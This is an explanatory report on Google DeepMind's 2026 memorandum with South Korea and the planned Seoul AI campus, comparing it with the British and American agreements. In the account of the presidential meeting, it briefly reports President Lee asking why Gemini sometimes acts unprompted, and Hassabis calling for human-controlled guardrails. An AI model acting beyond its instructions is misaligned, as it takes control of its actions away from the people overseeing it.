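# Google DeepMind's 2026 agreement with South Korea and the planned Google AI campus in Seoul

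## The parties, the AlphaGo anniversary and the events of 27 April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) in Seoul. An MOU states what two parties intend to do together and usually has no legal force. This one covers joint scientific research, the training of AI specialists and the responsible use of AI. The same afternoon President Lee Jae Myung met Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and the president's office announced that Google would open an "AI campus" in Seoul within the year. The signing took place in the hotel where a DeepMind program had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go ten years earlier, and both sides emphasized the anniversary.

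### Google DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 but, according to Quartz, left it in London and largely independent, while a separate research group, Google Brain, worked inside Google. In 2023 Google merged the two as Google DeepMind under Hassabis. He led it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

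The laboratory's main product is Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that write, program and answer questions. Gemini is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It runs the Google chatbot of the same name, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

DeepMind also builds specialised systems for scientists. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) includes AlphaFold under a heading about "frontier AI models". This is a loose use of the term, since AlphaFold is very good at one family of problems but can't be used for anything else.

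### The South Korean government

President Lee's government took office on 4 June 2025 and made AI an early priority. Samil PwC's *새정부출범 100일, 경제회복의시동을걸다* (2025), a review of its first hundred days, lists AI infrastructure (the "AI highway") among the core policies. The government wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, alongside the United States and China.

Most of that work falls to the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology). *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026), an overview of state support for AI, lists five tasks that concern AI among the government's 123 national tasks. The science ministry is responsible for four, which include work on computing infrastructure, home-grown AI models, specialist training and the groundwork for AI safety. The interior ministry is responsible for the fifth, the use of AI in government.

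Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, signed the memorandum for the Korean side. English-language reports sometimes spell his name Baek or Paik. Eight weeks earlier, his ministry had announced a memorandum with Singapore on science and technology. Kim Yong-beom, the presidential chief of staff for policy, sat in on President Lee's conversation with Hassabis and then described it to the press, so a good part of the public record of that day comes from his account.

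### The 2016 match

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, and before 2015 the best programs had reached only amateur strength. DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, combined a search through possible continuations with neural networks that picked out promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. DeepMind trained the networks on about 30 million moves from human games and then had the program play against copies of itself.

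AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Se-dol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, was a much stronger player than Fan and expected to beat AlphaGo in a landslide. He played five games against it at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

The most famous moment came in the second game, when AlphaGo played move 37 (counting both players' moves) on the fifth line from the edge. Most professionals would not have considered playing there, and the move came to be seen as pivotal to AlphaGo's win. Ten years later, Hassabis still cited it as evidence that AI can be creative, The Korea Times reported in *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026).

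South Koreans took the defeat hard. According to the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, newspapers ran headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and Jeong Ahram, Go correspondent for the daily JoongAng Ilbo, said of the evening after one loss, "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol."

Soon after the match, the science ministry drew up a strategy for the AI industry and promised a broader one for society as a whole. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the industrial strategy as a response to the surge of public attention. The state also pledged 1 trillion won (about $840 million at the time) for AI research over five years, with support for a new research centre that private companies were setting up near Seoul, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*.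 Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had given AI little attention before the match, and that investing in it afterwards became a popular catchphrase among officials.

The shock may not have done much for the country's standing in AI. *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026), an editorial in the Korean business daily Financial News on the day of the signing, argued that the country at the epicentre of the "AlphaGo shock" had been slow to respond and was still a latecomer. An editorial calling for more state support has reason to describe the past decade unfavourably, but the government itself concedes a lead to the United States and China by aiming for third place.

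### The meeting at Cheong Wa Dae

Hassabis had not visited South Korea since the match. President Lee received him at 3 p.m. on 27 April at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential compound also called the Blue House in English. Bae and Kim Yong-beom attended, along with the president's chief of staff and his senior secretary for AI. Google sent its global head of public policy, Wilson White, and the head of Google Korea. Hassabis brought a Go board that he and Lee Se-dol had signed.

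The conversation opened in front of reporters. President Lee told Hassabis that AlphaGo's victory over a Korean champion had shocked the entire nation, and asked whether anyone could still beat it. Hassabis thought this would now be extremely difficult, though a person and an AI playing together might have a chance against an AI. Lee then said that South Korea was investing heavily in AI, but nobody could know whether the technology would serve human welfare or be used to attack people and threaten peace. He also asked why Gemini sometimes did things nobody had told it to do.

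Hassabis replied that AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or using tools, will get more autonomy as AI grows more powerful. He expects this to make safety mechanisms, which he calls guardrails, more necessary. By the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, he argued, people will need guardrails that they can control. He uses AGI to mean AI able to do all the cognitive tasks that people can do.

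This part of the meeting is the best documented, but its exact wording is uncertain. The Asia Business Daily published two English versions of the exchange. In *President Lee: "Will AI Benefit Human Welfare and Peace?"*, Hassabis calls the 2016 contest "an important match to win" and the president replies that no one can beat "it", apparently the program. In *President Lee: "Gemini Sometimes Acts Unprompted"*, Hassabis calls it "an important match" and the president says no one could beat "him". Hassabis's words were presumably translated from English into Korean and back, so only the gist is reliable.

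### Kim's briefing

The rest of the conversation is known mainly through Kim, who briefed the press afterwards. He said Hassabis predicted AGI within five years, perhaps as early as 2030, and expected it to change society more than the Industrial Revolution did, and faster. According to Kim, the two men also discussed jobs and the distribution of wealth, and when President Lee raised basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual, Hassabis agreed that it was needed. Kim also announced the campus. He said he had asked Google to send at least ten researchers to Korea and Hassabis had agreed immediately.

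President Lee and Hassabis also discussed international rules. President Lee considered the existing standards for safe AI inadequate. Hassabis agreed, and attributed the problem to competition between companies and rivalry between the United States and China. *Google to open AI campus in Korea* (Yi, 2026) reports that he wanted countries such as South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore to build a common framework. Lee Sung Jun's summary in Diplomacy Journal, *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, lists the United States instead of the United Kingdom. This is probably a translation error, because Hassabis had just named American rivalry with China as part of the problem.

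Kim is a good witness because he was in the room, but he was not neutral. In the same briefing, he presented the visits of AI executives as proof of South Korea's rising value as a partner. MLex's *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026) summarises an official written account, including the president's question about basic income, but that account also comes from the Korean side. Google DeepMind mentioned the meeting only in a photo caption and wrote nothing about basic income, a date for AGI or the ten researchers. The evidence for Hassabis's views on basic income is therefore what Korean officials reported him as saying.

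The AGI forecast stands on firmer ground, because Hassabis repeated it in public a few hours later at most.

### The signing and the experts' meeting

Kim's briefing came before the ceremony, since he described the memorandum as something the two sides still planned to sign. Hassabis then went from Cheong Wa Dae to the Four Seasons Hotel, where he and Bae signed it. He told the audience that AGI would arrive within five years and that the change would be ten times greater and ten times faster than earlier industrial revolutions. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) had reminded his staff that when he and his partners started DeepMind in 2010, many people thought of general AI as science fiction and decades away.

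Bae spoke mostly about science. He said the ministry had long been preparing to change research with AI, and that projects would start in May around a new National Science AI Research Center. He also raised security, saying that Mythos, a model from DeepMind's American competitor Anthropic, had shown how far AI had moved into hacking, and that he hoped for joint research with DeepMind on using AI safely.

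The ministry's announcement and Google DeepMind's post are the two first-hand accounts of the agreement. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"* is the fullest report of the ministry's announcement, and DigitalToday reported much the same content independently of the presidential briefing. The two first-hand accounts cover the same broad subjects, but the ministry said more about safety research. Google DeepMind devoted most of its post to its own science models and one sentence to work with the Korean AI Safety Institute, the public body that studies and tests the risks of AI systems.

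After the ceremony the two organisations held a round table with Korean experts. Chaok Seok of Seoul National University and Wooyeon Kim of KAIST, a science and technology university, both work on biology and drug development. Yongkyun Yoo, who directs the new research centre, also took part, as did Haun Park, chief technology officer of the company AIM Intelligence and the only AI safety specialist there. The group discussed how AI could speed up scientific discovery and which projects the experts might take on with DeepMind.

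### The following two days

In 2016 Hassabis came for the AlphaGo match and had no other public engagements. This time he also met the heads of South Korea's four largest business groups, all on 28 April. He met Chung Eui-sun of Hyundai Motor Group first, had lunch with Koo Kwang-mo of LG, visited Lee Jae-yong of Samsung Electronics at about 3 p.m. and had dinner with Chey Tae-won of SK, according to Financial News' *Hassabis Meets Heads of Korea's Top Four Conglomerates to Discuss Expanding Cooperation* (2026).

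These meetings were private, and reports of what was discussed are largely inferred from existing business ties. Samsung puts Gemini on its Galaxy phones. SK hynix, SK's chip maker, supplies the high-bandwidth memory that Google's AI chips need. Hyundai owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, which had agreed earlier in the year to work with DeepMind on its humanoid robot, Atlas. Industry observers therefore guessed that the talks covered memory chips and robots, according to the Miami Herald's *Google DeepMind CEO meets South Korean business leaders* (2026), which includes no confirmation from any of the chairmen.

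29 April began with a closed breakfast round table for 17 companies, including Kakao, CJ ENM and GS Retail, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026). "Google for Korea 2026", the annual event of Google's Korean branch, followed at the Westin Josun hotel. Hassabis gave Lee Se-dol a plaque of appreciation there, and during the anniversary celebrations he played a commemorative game against another Korean professional, Shin Jin-seo.

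Lee Se-dol retired from professional play in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated", and now teaches at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology. In The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he described his match against AlphaGo as a stroke of luck and a turning point in his life. He said he had taken pride in playing creative Go, and AlphaGo had made him see how limited his perspective was.

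## What the memorandum says and how far it binds

Neither the science ministry nor Google DeepMind appears to have published the memorandum that Bae and Hassabis signed. The public knows its contents only from the two sides' summaries, which leave out whether it is legally binding, how long it runs and who pays. Google DeepMind reached a similar agreement with the British government in December 2025. The British government published that agreement in full, and it is the best available guide to what the Korean text might contain.

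### Contracts, treaties and purchases

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, so if a supplier breaks one, the customer can sue for damages. The two sides must have meant to take on legal duties, and they must have described those duties precisely enough for a judge to tell whether someone has failed to perform them. A promise to "deliver 200 computers by 1 June" is precise enough, but a promise to "explore collaborations" is too vague, because a single phone call might count as exploring.

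A treaty binds states under international law. Google is a company, so its agreement with a Korean ministry can't be a treaty. Governments also sign memoranda with one another when they want a written understanding without legal duties. They usually mark the difference by writing "participants" instead of "parties" and "will" instead of "shall". The American and British governments, for instance, called themselves "Participants" in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. In a memorandum, "will" therefore normally expresses an intention, not a duty.

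Procurement is the purchase of goods or services by a government, normally after inviting competing bids. A memorandum involves no sale, but it can help a company make one later, because officials and scientists who have spent a year using one firm's tools are likely to buy them.

Judges decide whether a document is binding by looking at what the signatories wrote and intended, not just its title. A paper headed "memorandum" can therefore include binding clauses, for example on confidentiality or on who owns the results of joint research. It is still fairly safe to infer that the Korean memorandum creates no enforceable duty to carry out the projects, because memoranda seldom do, the British one expressly does not, and both sides have described the Korean projects too loosely for a court to enforce.

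### Three areas and a working group

According to The Asia Business Daily, the first of the three areas, joint research, covers the life sciences, weather and climate, and "AI scientists". These are AI systems that do part of a researcher's work, such as proposing hypotheses. The ministry also wants the two sides to exchange researchers, with the new National Science AI Research Center as the base. The plans also include building and checking AI models, using scientific data, and supporting the ministry's research hubs for AI in biology.

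The main plan for talent is internships at Google DeepMind. The work on responsible use consists of joint research on safety frameworks and safeguards, with a role for the Korean AI Safety Institute. The ministry added that the two sides would keep discussing a "global AI hub" in Korea, but the reports don't explain what it would be.

A joint working group is supposed to discuss detailed projects under the memorandum and how to carry them out, which suggests that the two sides had settled few of them when they signed. The group will meet every quarter by video and once a year in person, according to both The Asia Business Daily and DigitalToday. Counting from the signing, the quarterly schedule implies one meeting by late July 2026 and another by late October. Google DeepMind's post does not mention the group.

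### "Will" and "will explore"

Google DeepMind made two fairly plain promises in its post. Google "will establish" an AI campus in its Seoul offices, and DeepMind "will collaborate" with the Korean AI Safety Institute. DeepMind was more tentative about the science. It "will begin by exploring collaborations" with Seoul National University, KAIST and three of the ministry's biology hubs. It "will explore" faster predictions with AlphaFold and ways to help Korea forecast extreme weather and run renewable energy on its power grids. It says only that it looks forward to advising the ministry on its AI Scientist Project.

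The ministry used firmer language, saying the two organisations "will collaborate" across several sciences and step up joint research. But this wording is so vague that, after a year, nobody could say the two sides had failed to "collaborate" in the life sciences unless they had done nothing at all.

Few of the promises have a date. The research center was due to open in May, but that was the ministry's own project. The president's office expected the campus within the year, but neither summary includes that deadline. The meetings have a set frequency, but no calendar has been published. Neither side has announced a sum of money or named a manager or official responsible for any of the projects.

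Accounts differ on how firmly the two sides committed to internships. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "exploring internship opportunities for Korean students". The Asia Business Daily's fuller report says the two sides will "identify" such opportunities, while its shorter version, *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'*, says they will develop them. DigitalToday reported the strongest commitment, that the two sides will "provide" internships. Translation probably explains part of the difference, since "identify" and "develop" could both stand for one Korean verb. Google DeepMind's cautious wording is the safest to rely on, because the company would have to take in the interns.

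Neither summary gives the number of interns, the length of their stay, their pay or where they would work. It is also unclear who could apply, because Google DeepMind wrote of students and the ministry of "AI talent", which could include graduates and working engineers. Google DeepMind also mentioned 50,000 scholarships for AI Essentials, a course in basic AI skills for job seekers, but Google had already provided those. The only published figure for how many people would move between the two sides comes from Kim Yong-beom's briefing, which mentioned ten researchers.

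### The British memorandum

Hassabis also signed the agreement with Britain, alongside Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, who heads the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The table compares DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) with what Google DeepMind and South Korea have disclosed about theirs.

| Subject | British text | Korean summaries |
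|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary and not legally binding | No information |
| Duration | 36 months from the last signature | No information |
| Money | No financial commitments | No sum |
| Procurement | No advantage or disadvantage for Google in later bids | No information |
| Company that signed | Google LLC, in California | Google DeepMind; legal entity unknown |
| Science models | Priority access for British researchers | Access through the campus; collaborations to explore |
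| Research facilities | Support for automated laboratories | AI campus in Google's Seoul offices |
| Internships | None | Opportunities to explore or identify |
| Public services and schools | Several tentative projects with Gemini | None |
| Safety | Joint research, and priority access to frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute | Joint research and best practices with the Korean institute |
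| Personal data | No processing between the two sides without a separate agreement | No information |
| Meetings | No schedule | Quarterly by video, yearly in person |

The biggest difference in substance is access. British researchers "will receive priority access" to Google DeepMind's latest science models and tools, and the text names four: AI co-scientist, which proposes and checks hypotheses; AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms; AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of mutations in DNA; and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. Google DeepMind listed the same four for Korea, plus AlphaFold, but never used the word "priority". Korean researchers may get much the same access in practice, but they have a weaker statement to point to if they don't.

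Britain's text is tentative in other places. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineers to government departments, "will explore" a Gemini service for them with Google's cloud business, and "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini that follows England's national curriculum. The Korean summaries contain nothing comparable on schools or public services, perhaps because its partner there is a science ministry. But Korea has the better arrangement for following up, because it has already agreed regular meetings with Google DeepMind. The British text has no working group or calendar, so British officials would have to arrange such meetings themselves.

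The procurement clause in the British memorandum addresses the concern that a free partnership might give Google a sales advantage. DSIT and Google agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in any competition for government business, and that the memorandum obliges neither of them to make a commercial deal. The Korean agreement may have a similar clause, but neither side has announced one, whereas DSIT (2025) said in its press release that the British agreement was voluntary and involved no money.

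The most concrete commitment of Google DeepMind's British partnership appeared in a company blog post and not in the signed memorandum, which is a reason for caution about the Korean summaries. In the post, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the company promised to open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and test hundreds of materials a day. In the British memorandum, the two sides only "work together to support the launch" of automated laboratories, with no date or owner specified. The Seoul campus could likewise be outside the Korean memorandum. Both sides announced the two together, but neither has said that the memorandum requires the campus.

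Google's large investment in Britain was also separate from Google DeepMind's memorandum with the UK government. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, noted that Google had earlier committed £5 billion to AI infrastructure and research in Britain. The memorandum added nothing to that sum.

### The American agreement and National Partnerships for AI

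Google DeepMind's commitments under the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up American science with AI, are more specific than those in the Korean memorandum. The US Department of Energy made agreements with 24 organisations for the programme. Kohli and Lue wrote in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* that scientists at all 17 of the department's national laboratories would get accelerated access to Google DeepMind's science tools. AI co-scientist was available from the day of the announcement, and AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext were to follow in early 2026. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind values the AI tools it is providing with the department at $40 million. American officials could therefore check within months whether the company had delivered what it promised, while Korean officials would first have to agree with the company on what it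 had promised them.

All three agreements belong to a programme that Google DeepMind's *National Partnerships for AI* describes as a global initiative for working with governments. The company lists five aims: better public services, scientific breakthroughs, education, security and resilience, and wider access to its technology with opportunities for local people. It tailors each partnership to the country and supports national ambitions that fit its own "mission and principles". The Korean agreement covers science, safety and local talent.

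Google DeepMind had hoped that the British agreement would be "a blueprint for other countries", and others have followed. India is among the partners, and Singapore joined in May 2026, three weeks after the signing in Seoul. Singapore's case suggests that a memorandum can lead to a longer partnership. Its new agreement builds on one from 2022, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (MDDI, 2026). Google DeepMind also already had researchers in Singapore, having opened a laboratory there the year before the new agreement (Google DeepMind, 2026).

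The programme's web page lists working projects for some partners, such as a model for detecting scams in Singapore and a British prototype meant to halve the time planning decisions take. For South Korea, it lists only the April announcement. This is weak evidence of how the Korean partnership is going, because India has no separate project there either, and Britain and Singapore both started earlier.

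### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, a hundred days after the signing in Seoul, Google announced that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chair. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory, including the development of Gemini and frontier research. Nolan (2026) confirmed in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president, not a chief executive, and reports to Pichai.

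PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarises a Financial Times report of 29 July that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the past year. Google confirmed that the staff had moved to Gemini projects and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had left, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced in June that he was going to Anthropic. A spokesperson for the laboratory told Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that many of the moves were more than a year old, and AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still available.

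If the spokesperson is right, the AlphaFold team was already breaking up in April, when Google DeepMind told South Korea it would "explore" faster predictions with AlphaFold. Korean biologists can still use the existing tool, as more than 85,000 researchers in the country have, but they have less reason to expect its inventors to help them improve it.

The change of strategy may suit other parts of the Korean agreement better. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science team, said it had long organised its work around single grand challenges but that "the strategy has evolved". The laboratory now also builds Gemini-powered systems that help scientists with many kinds of problem, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Two of these systems, AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve, were on the list for Korea.

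People close to the laboratory disagree about how much the change at the top matters. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said anonymously that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Many staff were unhappy at the time about delayed models and military contracts. A Google spokesperson denied the shift and said Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Google did decide to merge the laboratory's non-technical support teams with its own, according to a Reuters report in the Korean daily Electronic Times. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the new titles meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

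If Peers is right that Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of daily work, the reorganisation took little away from the partnership with South Korea, but the man who made the promises in Seoul was not the one who assigned the staff to keep them. Kavukcuoglu's public priorities lie elsewhere. In late November he told the Financial Times that Google was back among the leaders in frontier AI, according to 이 (2026), *구글 딥마인드 수장 "AI 선두권 복귀"…AGI 개발 속도*, in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo. Hassabis still works with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and may have more time for foreign governments than before.

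A contract would have made these questions less important, because it binds a company whoever runs it. If Google LLC signed the Korean agreement, as it did the British one, South Korea is still dealing with the same company. Had a contract set a number of researchers or a budget, the ministry could have insisted on them in August. Moving scientists to Gemini broke no known promise to South Korea, because nobody had promised particular scientists. Hassabis's spoken agreement to send ten researchers is the commitment most at risk, because it depended on his word as chief executive and he no longer manages the staff.

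### Signs of follow-up

The clearest sign that the two sides kept working after the signing is a ZDNet Korea exclusive from 20 May 2026, about three weeks later, on government discussions about adopting AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve. ZDNet Korea lists the exclusive beside a later article on Google DeepMind's reorganisation, 김 (2026), *구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여*. "Adopting" could mean a free trial or a purchase. A purchase would require a procurement contract, with a price and duties that a court can enforce.

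By early December 2026, neither side appeared to have announced a meeting of the working group or the placement of any interns. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the group had not met, since officials often hold video calls without telling the press. Internships are harder to arrange without publicity because students have to hear about them to apply, but a programme that the two sides began planning in the summer of 2026 might not take its first students until 2027.

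## The Google AI campus in Seoul

Google's AI campus will be in remodelled premises rather than a new building, and it will be smaller than the word "campus" suggests. Google DeepMind described it as "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices". According to the science ministry, Google will completely remodel its existing campus for start-ups in Gangnam, a business district in the south of the city. The two descriptions are compatible if Google counts the start-up campus among its Seoul offices, as it presumably does. *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea*, published in The Asia Business Daily the day after the signing, gives the site's area as about 2,000 square metres. An ordinary office of that size holds roughly 130 to 200 people.

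Google DeepMind wants Korean academics and research institutes to work at the campus with Google's AI experts, use the company's science models and attend programmes and events. Kim Yong-beom, the presidential policy chief, described the access more generously in his briefing, saying that Korea's top scientists could "freely conduct joint research using Google's latest models". He said Google would also take on interns there.

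### What kind of place it would be

Nobody has announced any computing hardware for the Seoul campus. Researchers there would presumably use Google's models over the internet while data centres elsewhere did the computing, so the campus would not add to South Korea's supply of computing power. Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, need a lot of electricity but few people, and they can be very expensive. *구글, '유럽 AI 거점'으로 핀란드 낙점…데이터센터에 20조원 투자* (김, 2026) reports that Google plans to spend at least €13 billion on data centres and energy projects in Finland by 2028.

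The Seoul campus is supposed to host joint research with outsiders on subjects such as the life sciences, energy, weather and climate. Google has not announced a permanent research team for it. By contrast, Google DeepMind has a corporate research laboratory in Singapore, where Google planned a team of its own research scientists and software engineers to improve Gemini and other frontier AI.

Under Google's plan, university researchers would come to the company's premises, where Google would normally control access. The American chip company Nvidia, by contrast, announced a joint laboratory with KAIST inside the university's graduate school of AI in Seoul. Google's campus would not award degrees, but it would have a training role. Hassabis spoke of "internships at our AI hub", which suggests that at least some interns would work in Seoul rather than at Google DeepMind's offices in London.

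The Gangnam site already serves start-ups, and both Kim and the ministry listed start-ups among the campus's future users. Google DeepMind's post doesn't mention them. The announcements leave open whether the existing start-up programmes will continue after the building work or give up some of their space to visiting scientists.

The campus would therefore be mostly a shared workplace for Google staff and Korean scientists, with some training and perhaps some help for start-ups. Its value depends heavily on the Google staff. Korean researchers can use many of Google's models remotely, as AlphaFold's Korean users already do, but they can't easily spend a few weeks working in person with someone who knows how a model works and where it fails.

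### Who would use it

Google DeepMind's first candidates are Seoul National University, KAIST and the ministry's three AI Bio Innovation Hubs, but it has not named a department, research group or project at any of them. Financial News also listed established companies and expected Google DeepMind's researchers to take part directly in large projects under K-Moonshot, the government's programme for using AI in science.

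The ministry has also given two places overlapping roles. It described the campus as a hub for scientific cooperation with Google DeepMind, although its own National Science AI Research Center is supposed to be the base for joint research. A joint project between a Korean biologist and a Google engineer could plausibly belong in either. Deciding how to divide the work may be up to the joint working group.

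### Three disagreements in the reports

News reports differ on whether the campus is a world first, whether Google agreed to send staff, and whether the memorandum covers the campus. Most of the confusion comes from Kim's briefing. Reuters' *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (Kim and Jin, 2026) and The Next Web's *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* (2026) both spread widely in English. The table compares them with the Korean reports and Google DeepMind's post.

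| Source | "First" | Staff from Google | Memorandum and campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Jin (Reuters) | First of its kind in the world for Google | At least 10 engineers from the US headquarters; Hassabis would consider it | Memorandum "on the campus" |
| The Next Web | First of its kind in the world for Google DeepMind | At least 10 engineers from the US headquarters; Hassabis accepted | Memorandum "on the campus" |
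| Yi, updated version | No claim | At least 10; Hassabis "instantly accepted" | Memorandum on research, skills and responsible use |
| The Asia Business Daily, 27 April | First outside the UK | At least 10 researchers; Google "immediately agreed" | Campus listed separately |
| Asia Business Daily, 28 April | First overseas | 10 DeepMind employees; Hassabis "responded positively" | Campus listed separately |
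| Google DeepMind | No claim | No mention | Google will establish the campus |

These are not six independent witnesses. Google DeepMind wrote for itself, but the other five depend largely on what Korean officials told the press.

### First in the world, or first outside Britain

Kim may have made both claims, or reporters may have shortened "the first outside the UK" to "the first". An early version of Yi's article in The Korea Times also called the campus the first of its kind in the world. The newspaper removed those words within two hours of publication without giving a reason. By then the claim had spread, and Quartz later repeated it while reporting that the campus would be inside Google's existing offices.

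Google had already opened an "AI Campus" in London in November 2024, but that campus is for teenagers, not research scientists. *Google launches the London AI Campus* (Weinstein, 2024) described a two-year education pilot in the borough of Camden, which started with 32 sixth-form students, roughly 16 to 18 years old. They get lessons on AI, mentors from Google and Google DeepMind, and practical projects in fields such as health and the arts. Seoul would be the first city outside Britain with a Google site of that name.

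A closer match opened in Germany seven weeks before the signing in Seoul. *We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin* (Matias, 2026) describes the centre as a hub where staff from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud would meet people from science, business and politics. At the opening, Google also announced a long-term research partnership with the Technical University of Munich and the research centre Helmholtz Munich. Seoul might still differ from Berlin if outside scientists carry out joint research there, as Kim promised. But the Seoul campus is the "first in the world" only under a definition that excludes both London and Berlin, so "first outside the UK" is safer, as long as it refers to the name.

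### The ten engineers

Kim made two statements about staff that are not quite consistent. In Yi's report, he said that Hassabis "agreed to actively consider" sending researchers, and then that Hassabis "instantly accepted our request to send at least 10". Reuters reported the first statement, and The Next Web put the second in its opening summary. The Asia Business Daily's account of the briefing also contains both, so one reporter's mistake is unlikely to explain the difference.

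Hassabis may have promised to send ten people, or he may have agreed only to look into sending some and not objected when Kim suggested ten as a minimum. The second reading fits the other evidence better. A day later, The Asia Business Daily wrote only that Hassabis had "responded positively" and that Google DeepMind was considering the move, and the company published no number. There is also no public start date, length of stay or list of names.

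The reports also differ on who would come. Reuters mentioned engineers from Google's American headquarters, while The Asia Business Daily mentioned Google DeepMind employees. The difference could matter a good deal to Korean biologists, because Google DeepMind's scientists would know AlphaFold and AlphaGenome far better than a typical Google engineer.

Ten people would be a small team. Split equally among the two universities and three biology hubs, there would be two per institution, leaving nobody for start-ups. They may also be harder to spare since the August reorganisation, which concentrated core researchers on products, as 김 reported in ZDNet Korea.

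### Who is building it

Both signatories of the agreement describe the campus as something Google will set up. KPL's *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026), which carries a text from the Korean news agency Yonhap, lists the campus alongside the internships as a measure to support top AI talent. Reuters, however, wrote that South Korea and Google had "agreed to build" the campus and were signing a memorandum on it. Taken literally, this would make the campus a joint project, perhaps with shared costs, and the main subject of the agreement.

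The signatories' accounts are a better guide here than the Reuters report, which summarised Kim's briefing in a few short points. Whatever the memorandum says about the campus, Google is building it and presumably paying for it. No budget is public for building or running it.

### AMD's research centre

Three months after signing with Google DeepMind, the ministry agreed on a similar-sounding facility with AMD, an American chip maker. Bae and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, signed a memorandum in San Francisco on 23 July 2026, under which AMD will prepare an "AI Center of Excellence" in South Korea. According to *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center* (Nam, 2026), the centre is meant to support joint research and cooperation with Korean companies, universities and institutes. It will also develop software for AI chips and test computing technology.

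In these respects, AMD's centre resembles Google's campus with a different speciality. But AMD also expects the centre to support its own AI software development worldwide, which makes it partly a corporate laboratory and gives AMD a commercial reason to staff it. On 7 October, when Su met the second vice minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, AMD announced that it would set up the centre by the end of the year and hire hundreds of researchers (Hyun, 2026, *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds*). Even 200 researchers would be twenty times the minimum that Kim requested from Google.

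AMD has publicly committed to a rough number of jobs, in the hundreds, while Google has not committed to any. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because AMD has no hiring schedule, and in July the company and the ministry had yet to define the scope and location of their projects. New recruits would also need time to learn AMD's technology, whereas ten experienced people from Google could help Korean scientists from their first week.

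### Status in December 2026

Searches of Korean and English news on 6 December 2026 found no report that the campus had opened, and no mention of a director, new staff or a delay. The searches were not exhaustive, and Google still had more than three weeks to meet the deadline the president's office had announced.

However, the campus is unlikely to have opened without anyone noticing. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, attended the launch of the London campus, and President Lee's government has at least as much reason to publicise the one in Seoul. The ministry also publicly reviewed its AMD agreement only eleven weeks after signing it. A delay would be easier to miss, because Google has not published an opening date or a construction timetable.

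## K-Moonshot and the National Science AI Research Center

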